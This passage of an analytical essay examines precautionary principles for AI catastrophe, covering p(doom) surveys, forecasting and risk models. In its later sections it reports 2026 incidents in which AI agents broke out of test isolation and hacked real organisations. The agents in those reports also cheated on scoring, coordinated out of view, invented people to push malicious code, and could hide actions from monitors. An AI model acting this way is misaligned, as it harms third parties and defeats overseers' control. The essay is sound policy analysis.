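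Farber concludes that decision-makers should not pretend to have precise probabilities in such cases. He proposes an "α-precautionary principle", under which they average the worst and best expected results that are plausible enough to consider, with a weight of α on the worst. For the project with a probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, the worst and best expected results are −31 and about +19, so a decision-maker would stop it if α were above about 0.38. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maxmin expected utility. At lower values, decision-makers also give weight to what Sunstein calls miracles. Farber thinks the principle supports strong precautions against climate change but weaker ones for nanotechnology, where the best case is more valuable. No theorem determines α, and he wants public officials to choose it openly instead of leaving the choice inside an expert's model.

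## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be assigned

Officials who followed Farber would have to decide which probabilities are plausible before weighing the worst against the best. For AI, they could choose from the many personal estimates that people in the industry exchange under the name "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Several narrowed principles apply only when nobody can assign a probability, and it is unclear whether a guess without a scientific basis counts as assigning one.

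### Three meanings of "unassignable"

If assigning a probability only means stating a number, people can do it for nearly anything, including whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Language models can also produce such numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

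It could also be impossible to assign a probability because no evidence supports one number over another, however many estimates people offer. Sunstein makes this point when he asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. Under bounded uncertainty, the evidence rules out some numbers but leaves a wide range.

The principles differ in what they require:

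| Principle | What must be true of the probability |
|---|---|
| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle, expected value and premium | Someone can estimate it, even if it is tiny |
| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle, maximin | No evidence supports a particular number or a useful range |
| Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle | People may learn more about the danger |
| Gardiner's core principle | No reliable estimate exists; on Hopster's reading, an untrustworthy range also qualifies |
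| Steel's principle | No model has proved reliable at this kind of prediction |
| Taleb and colleagues' ruin principle | It is not practically zero |
| Farber's α-precautionary principle | Officials can say which estimates are plausible |

None of the principles requires that people be unable to state a probability, so none is ruled out just because people give p(doom) estimates. But if good evidence supported one of those estimates, neither maximin nor Gardiner's principle would apply.

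### Estimates from researchers and forecasters

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

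The main risk question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the sample. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

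Forecasters have usually given lower numbers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting short-range political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%.

The institute has since set up a standing panel, which answers new questions every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and roughly half from disagreement between experts. About half of the spread would therefore remain even if the experts resolved their disagreements. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel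 also considered in 2026 a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This question is clearer than one about "disempowerment", which respondents may interpret differently.

The definition of catastrophe matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. The experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of the risks, they judged a catastrophe by 2030 more than 10% likely under business as usual. Even with cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

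But a catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is under 0.1% of the world's annual income, and few defenders of a narrowed precautionary principle would call it catastrophic. The estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' estimates do not imply that figure, but it suggests that they were not describing events on the scale of extinction.

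Some current and former employees of AI companies give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

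The three estimates measure different things. Williams estimates the risk if governments and companies do nothing, so that figure cannot be averaged with an estimate that allows for their response. It is closer to what a regulator needs, but only if someone also estimates the risk with regulation.

### Wording and averaging

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier AI Impacts survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method as more robust than people have thought. The latest figures partly support her, because the mean was nearly the same for the general question (18.3%) as for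 the three versions together (18.2%).

Still, every version of the question mentions extinction, so this agreement does not resolve Dietterich's objection. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. As Portfolio points out, the two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

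Other changes of wording can shift the answers by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would become automatable. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts does not claim to understand it.

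The Forecasting Research Institute found a more extreme result in a 2023 survey of the public. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent said 5%. When the question gave examples of rare events and asked for odds, the median was about one in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but many may also write "10%" to mean "unlikely, though not negligible".

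Even when people agree on the question, analysts must decide how to combine their answers. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published an aggregate of 9.7%, a geometric mean, while the ordinary average of the six estimates is 17.3%. One forecaster wrote that they wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

The 40% estimate shows what may lie behind such a number. Its author gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it did not. Then

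0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The calculation is correct and shows where someone else might disagree. But each of its three inputs is as much a personal judgement as the answer.

### Debate and the record of past forecasts

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the worried group's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other after weeks of debate, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments.

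The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the disagreement was about matters that nobody expected to settle soon. Waiting a few years therefore seems unlikely to turn uncertainty into risk, although people could still learn more than they expected from a surprising event.

The record on AI progress gives some reason to distrust low forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. AI Impacts' respondents have also given earlier dates in each survey for machines that can do every task. Their median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

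Forecasts for 2026 went out of date even faster. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

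These mistakes matter much less to a sceptic who thinks that even a very capable AI would find it hard to kill everyone than to one whose low estimate depends on slow progress. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and success at forecasting AI results in mathematics competitions is weak evidence of skill at predicting it.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can assign a trustworthy probability to human extinction from AI. A trustworthy probability comes from counting similar cases, as an insurer does, or from calculating it with a well-tested theory, and in their view neither is possible here. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and nobody can check how well forecasters predict events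 this rare.

Small probability estimates are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent dangers, and another gives 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still a 37% chance that none of the dangers occurs, in which case the second will look more accurate. Estimates of AI extinction are even harder to check because there are not 100 comparable questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

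Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, also objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Her objection appears in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on a WIRED article.

Defenders of expected utility would answer that a government has to decide anyway, and that either choice implies a view about how likely a catastrophe is. But having to decide does not make anyone's estimate of that probability more reliable.

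Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, did not consider experts' predictions "a reliable guide to objective truth", but did think them one important source of evidence. The predictions may be most useful for judging whether a threat is realistic. Agreement among qualified people is one of Hopster's criteria for this, and about half of the researchers in the latest survey gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even if 10% is the wrong number, this agreement distinguishes the fear of AI from the fear of 5G networks.

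Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that although scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction from AI, states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk because people generally agree that it is not zero. A nonzero probability is too weak a condition to support a precautionary principle, since the chance that a carbon tax leads to nuclear war is not zero either. Their argument is better if "not zero" means that there is a credible mechanism and many experts take it seriously.

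Even a shared estimate would not be enough to choose a policy. AI Impacts asked the same researchers which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one.

### Risk models

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident at a nuclear plant by breaking the accident into steps, and several groups have begun to do the same for AI. In late 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In their method, an analyst first estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do when they don't have AI. Experts then judge how much an AI model with given test results would change each quantity. SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks, which have many past cases.

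*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly divides the path to extinction, treating the collapse of civilisation and the death of every human as separate events. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. The chance of extinction is then the chance of the dangerous process multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. If the process had a 10% chance of occurring, and the chance that someone survived it were between 50% and 99.9%, the chance of extinction would be between 5% and 0.01%.

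A single uncertain step can produce a 500-to-1 range of estimates. With five steps, each between 30% and 80% likely given the one before, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 33%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster, which makes the total too low. Risk models are therefore more useful for identifying which step deserves research than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

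They are most useful when some of the inputs are measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, suggests that few such measurements are available for AI. In passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), it describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. For most risks, there are few systematic data on how often harm occurs or how severe it is. It is also unclear whether current safeguards will work on more capable models, and AI progress through 2030 could stop near the present level or accelerate dramatically.

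### Biological misuse and loss of control

The evidence is weaker for some kinds of AI catastrophe than for others. Someone using AI to cause a pandemic would still have to do laboratory work, and researchers can test whether a model helps with that. Hong and colleagues published such a trial, with 153 novices, in February 2026. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

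In groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people against five. A rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. So the trial is good evidence that those models did not raise novices' success rate to 20% or 30%, but they could still have nearly doubled it. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the results may not apply to later ones or to people with laboratory training.

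To estimate the risk, an analyst needs to know not only the success rate but also how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, whether a developer's safeguards would stop them, and how far the disease would spread. Past attacks, outbreaks and safeguard tests provide some evidence on each of these. The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate, because a single determined group could make the historical average irrelevant. Researchers can reasonably hope to narrow the range of probability estimates for biological misuse, though they have not yet reduced it to a single number.

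There is no record of events comparable to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, so some of the early steps can happen, but no one knows what fraction of such incidents would lead to disaster if models were more capable. Models also keep changing, so even a long series of incidents might be of little use in estimating the risk from the next model.

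Capability tests are the obvious substitute for a historical record, but they are least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most here. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, where a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The test therefore cannot show whether a model could pursue a plan for weeks. Even a model with that ability would escape its developer's control only if it also pursued something the developer did not want and the developer failed to stop it.

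Some of the missing evidence exists but is not public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data because they could have helped its competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

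A developer may have data about a danger that a regulator lacks, so the two may face different degrees of uncertainty about it. If the precautionary principle applies only when evidence is missing, whether it applies can depend on whose evidence is used. A developer should not be able to avoid precautions by citing estimates that look favourable while withholding the data behind them. A regulator who could demand that data should not treat the probability as unknowable.

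### What a range does to the principles

Suppose officials agree that an AI project has a 1% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would have a utility of -1,000, and stopping the project would have a utility of 0. The best choice depends on how much utility the project would produce if it went well.

| Gain if it goes well | Break-even probability | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 10% | Maxmin expected utility | Maximin |
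|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | −5 | −96 | Stop | Stop |
| 20 | 2% | +10 | −82 | Stop | Stop |
| 200 | 17% | +188 | +80 | Go ahead | Stop |

With a gain of 5, the project is a mistake at every probability in the range, so officials can reject it without a precautionary principle. With a gain of 200, it is worthwhile at every probability in the range, and only officials using maximin would reject it. With a gain of 20, the answer depends on which probability in the range is correct. Farber's officials would then stop the project if they gave the worst estimate a weight above about 0.11, which takes only mild caution.

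If we have a trustworthy range for the probability of catastrophe, the reason for using maximin therefore disappears, and weighted caution takes its place. The range does not affect the irreversible-harm principle, which requires only that we might learn more later, or the ruin principle, which would apply at 1% as well as at 10%. Steel's principle could also still apply if the range came from an untested model.

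Sunstein's expected-value grade is easier to use once a probability has been assigned. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At $6 million each, that is $480 trillion, several times the world's annual income. Even the sceptics' 0.12% comes to about $58 trillion. Nobody could pay these sums, but they suggest that the argument for some precaution depends more on how much a given precaution would reduce the danger, and what people would lose by taking it, than on whether the sceptics or the worried group are right.

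This assumes that the range can be trusted. For loss of control, 1% to 10% would be a summary of opinions, and the evidence does not rule out the 0.12% and 20% that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration defended after weeks of debate. Gardiner's first condition covers estimates that people have reason to discount sharply, so loss of control meets it, though it may not meet his condition on gains.

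An unreliable range also makes weighted caution less stable than the table suggests. Officials could raise the upper limit from 10% to 20% with no new evidence about a project, because they had changed their view of whose estimate to take seriously. The project with a gain of 200 would then have a worst-case expected utility of −40, and maxmin expected utility would require them to stop it.

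## At which stage of AI development catastrophic or irreversible harm could occur

Even if officials agreed on a range for the probability of catastrophe, they would still have to decide which activity to restrict. Developers can stop or withdraw a model at most stages, but how much that undoes depends on what the model has already done and who else has a copy.

| Step | What it undoes | What remains |
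|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Further actions by the model in that run | Effects on outside systems, and habits the model has already learned |
| Deleting the weights | The model itself, if nobody else has a copy | Knowledge of how to build it |
| Withdrawing a hosted service | Further use | Whatever users have already made or learned |
| Recalling published weights | Almost nothing | Every copy that people have downloaded |
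| Retracting a published method | Almost nothing | The knowledge, though people can sometimes repair the weakness it exploits |

### Pretraining

A model that only predicts text has no direct way to harm anyone, but pretraining creates weights that someone could steal. It also gives the model much of the knowledge that later training turns into useful or dangerous skills.

Pretraining is also the easiest stage to undo, because deleting the only copy of the weights eliminates the model. The money spent on training is a sunk cost, which is irreversible in the economists' sense but not a grave loss to society.

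Judge Breyer's worry about half-finished projects may still apply, because a developer that has paid for pretraining has a reason to continue. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI abandoned one model during its later training, after a safety incident in September, and quarantined the weights of another after an incident in July. But the July model was only for research, so shelving it cost less than cancelling a product would have.

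### Reinforcement learning

A model that uses tools can affect outside systems while still in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning in May and June on several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the tasks, the agents (copies of a model that work with tools) were supposed to stay offline and have no contact with one another. On 12 May, one agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

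An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the staff who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

Training can also create dangerous habits. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to one of these models, and that training then reinforced them. Such habits stay in the weights after the run ends, so training may cause harm that people first notice during testing or deployment. The developer can delete the model or try to train the habit away, but only after noticing it.

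On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

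The agent did no known damage, but two and a half hours is a long time for software that works this fast. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the July incident took less than four hours to find a method of cheating that worked across a whole test. Being able to stop a run is useful only if someone does so before the agents cause lasting harm. The September incident happened after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its controls in response to the July one.

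### Testing before release

The most serious incident of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack and had fewer safeguards in place than it uses for customers. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

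About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the incident. Some declined to take part in the attack, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the tasks agents discussed there, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answers but continued because they expected the scoring software to check how they had found them. The software did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

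Much of this account comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, so the investigation is weaker evidence about the training runs in May and June.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

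The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third case in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused.

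| Case | Barriers to the outside world | Effect outside | Time before the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation, which failed; reduced safeguards | Break-in at Hugging Face; some private data taken | About nine days after the break-in |
| Anthropic, from April | Internet open by mistake; release safeguards absent | Three organisations breached | Up to about three months |
| AISI, July | Internet open on purpose; filters against hacking switched off | 19 unsanctioned actions; no known harm | Up to three days |
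| OpenAI, September | Isolation with a gap | Questions sent to a chatbot | Run stopped about 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

These cases are good evidence that models can affect outside systems before release. The main model in the July break-in was for internal research, and one of Anthropic's three was an internal test model. AISI's case instead suggests that a model can be dangerous in a laboratory even if filters on the version sold to customers would block the same behaviour.

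None of the incidents was catastrophic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Even after replacing stolen credentials, an organisation cannot make exposed data secret again. That loss is permanent, but not grave enough to fall under a principle about irreversible harm.

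The test conditions also explain part of the behaviour. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. That description fits the open internet connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because in all four of its runs the model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real and continued. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

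These results cannot be used to estimate a general accident rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while 10 in 122 is about one in 12. The rate also varied by model within AISI's exercise, where agents acted without permission in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

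Of these actions, the attempt to alter public software had the most potential for widespread harm, because everyone who installed the software could have received the malicious code. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model did publish a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A much more capable model might do far more damage in an hour, but nobody has shown that such an attack could kill millions of people.

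Later disclosures suggest these were not isolated events. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted not disclosing this publicly. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

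### Internal use and hosted release

A developer can end internal use quickly. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI gave some employees access to a new model, halted access when the model misbehaved, and later restored it with restrictions. In one test, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model followed a benchmark's public instructions instead.

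Withdrawing a model does not undo the work it has done on its successor. If the model had left a hidden flaw in the next model's training, for example, the flaw would remain until someone found it. None of the 2026 cases shows this, but monitoring is not yet good enough to rule it out. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have exploited a weakness in OpenAI's systems to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

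When a developer hosts a released model, outsiders can misuse it, but the developer can add protections that were missing from the tests. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic says its release safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. Each company produced its own finding after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

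A low attack rate per run is not enough to show that a service with millions of users is safe. If safeguards make an attack 100 times less likely in each run, but customers start 10,000 times as many runs as testers did, the expected number of attacks is 100 times higher than in testing. The real number should be far lower, because most customers give a model tasks that are much less likely to prompt an attack than an almost impossible hacking test.

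The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time or ban users. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Either step prevents further help from the model but cannot erase what users have already learned, so a hosted release could still contribute to irreversible harm.

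### Theft of weights

Someone could steal a model's weights as soon as pretraining has produced them, even if the developer never releases the model. Deleting the original after a theft does not affect the stolen copy, and it makes it harder for the developer to study what the thief has.

A stolen model can be easier to contain than a published one. The thief needs powerful computers to run a frontier model and may not want to share it, so a government might be able to find and seize the copy. But someone first has to notice the theft, and the two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not known about the intrusions until it told them.

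A model might also steal its own weights by copying them to an outside computer. If it could keep running there, its developer could no longer shut it down. Anthropic says that none of its models copied their weights in the three incidents. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. OpenAI's account of the July incident does not mention agents copying weights either, but they gained administrator access inside its network, which would help someone trying to steal weights.

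Because a model's weights could be stolen, the irreversible-harm principle has some force even before release. It supports strong security for the weights. It would support a decision not to train the model only if the model were dangerous enough and its weights could not be reliably secured.

### Publication of weights and methods

Publishing weights is a deliberate and irreversible choice, and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

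The danger of publishing a model's weights depends on what people can do with the model. A weak model's weights, once published, are permanently available but may never cause serious harm, so irreversibility alone does not trigger a narrowed principle. However, users may find better tools for a published model or train it further, so tests at the time of release could underestimate what it will eventually be able to do.

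Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging governments not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that such models carry distinct risks but argued that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'.

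Publishing a method is irreversible in a similar way, because nobody can make people forget a more efficient way to train models or a way to make a pathogen more dangerous. When a software flaw is published, people can at least repair it. While testing its defences after the September incident, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. Anyone who installs the update is protected, even though attackers can read the record. The nearest equivalent for a dangerous pathogen is a vaccine, but it would take much longer to reach everyone.

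### How long withholding a model keeps options open

Withholding a model's weights lets the developer change its decision later, but does not stop others from publishing a similar model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and AISI found that the gap had narrowed over two years. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic but outperforms some advanced closed models on certain tasks.

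A developer can withhold a dangerous model indefinitely, but if the four-month estimate is right, an open equivalent will probably appear after about four months. Anything people hope to learn or do before dangerous abilities become widely available has to fit into that time, so a year-long study would finish about eight months too late. In the OpenAI case, 106 days, or about three and a half months, passed between the first agent's note on 12 May and the publication of the investigations on 26 August.

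Four months could still help cybersecurity, since defenders could use a withheld model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It would help less against biological misuse, where defences take longer to build.

The estimate is an average for general ability, so the lag could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology. Such comparisons also rely mostly on released models, so they leave out the time a developer has a closed model before releasing it. A new ability may therefore take longer than four months to get from a laboratory to the public as open weights.

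The lag also depends on what developers do. It would shrink if the leading companies paused while others continued. It could grow if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models. If open-weight developers rely on methods that the leading companies publish, more secrecy at those companies would also lengthen the lag.

One developer may do little harm by publishing a dangerous model if someone else will release an equivalent in four months, since the danger only arrives four months earlier. But if every developer reasons this way, each will publish because it expects the others to. Like Sandin's surgeons prescribing antibiotics, they could together produce a result to which each thought its own decision contributed too little to matter. Preserving the option for longer would require several developers, or the governments that regulate them, to act together to withhold dangerous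 models.

Even if developers withhold a model's weights, some dangerous groups might obtain similar models. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* predicts that governments, including some hostile to the United States, will soon have comparable hacking abilities if they do not already. Withholding weights would still limit how many people could misuse such a model, which matters most if the main danger comes from small groups. It offers less protection against loss of control, because a single developer or government running an uncontrollable model could cause a catastrophe.

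## What precautions cost and how AI developers and laws set safety margins

A developer has to decide whether to withhold or restrict a model before anyone knows exactly what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Both companies have also applied those safeguards when tests could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

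### The "cannot rule out" trigger

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if at least 30% of novices can complete a hazardous laboratory task with its help. In a small trial, 20% succeed, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The company would add safeguards at once under a "cannot rule out" trigger, but would do nothing if it waited for proof that the model was dangerous.

This resembles strong precaution, because doubt about safety is enough to require action. But the doubt must concern a specified ability and remain after testing, and the usual response is a safeguard rather than a halt. Under Sunstein's cost test, the same doubt can justify a safeguard such as a filter without justifying a halt. If unnecessary safeguards would cost 1 and having them when needed would save 99, they are worthwhile when the chance of needing them is above 1%. For a long halt that cost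 30 and saved the same amount, that chance would have to be above 23%.

Anthropic used this trigger in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for a model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that reached these thresholds, and for any model Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below them". Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on the relevant tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model required those protections.

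Anthropic added classifiers, programs that block requests and answers that could help someone make such weapons. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally affected harmless requests. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy them, which would give staff time to notice before the loss became irreversible. Anthropic could remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary.

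OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards in June, while its models were still approaching that level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

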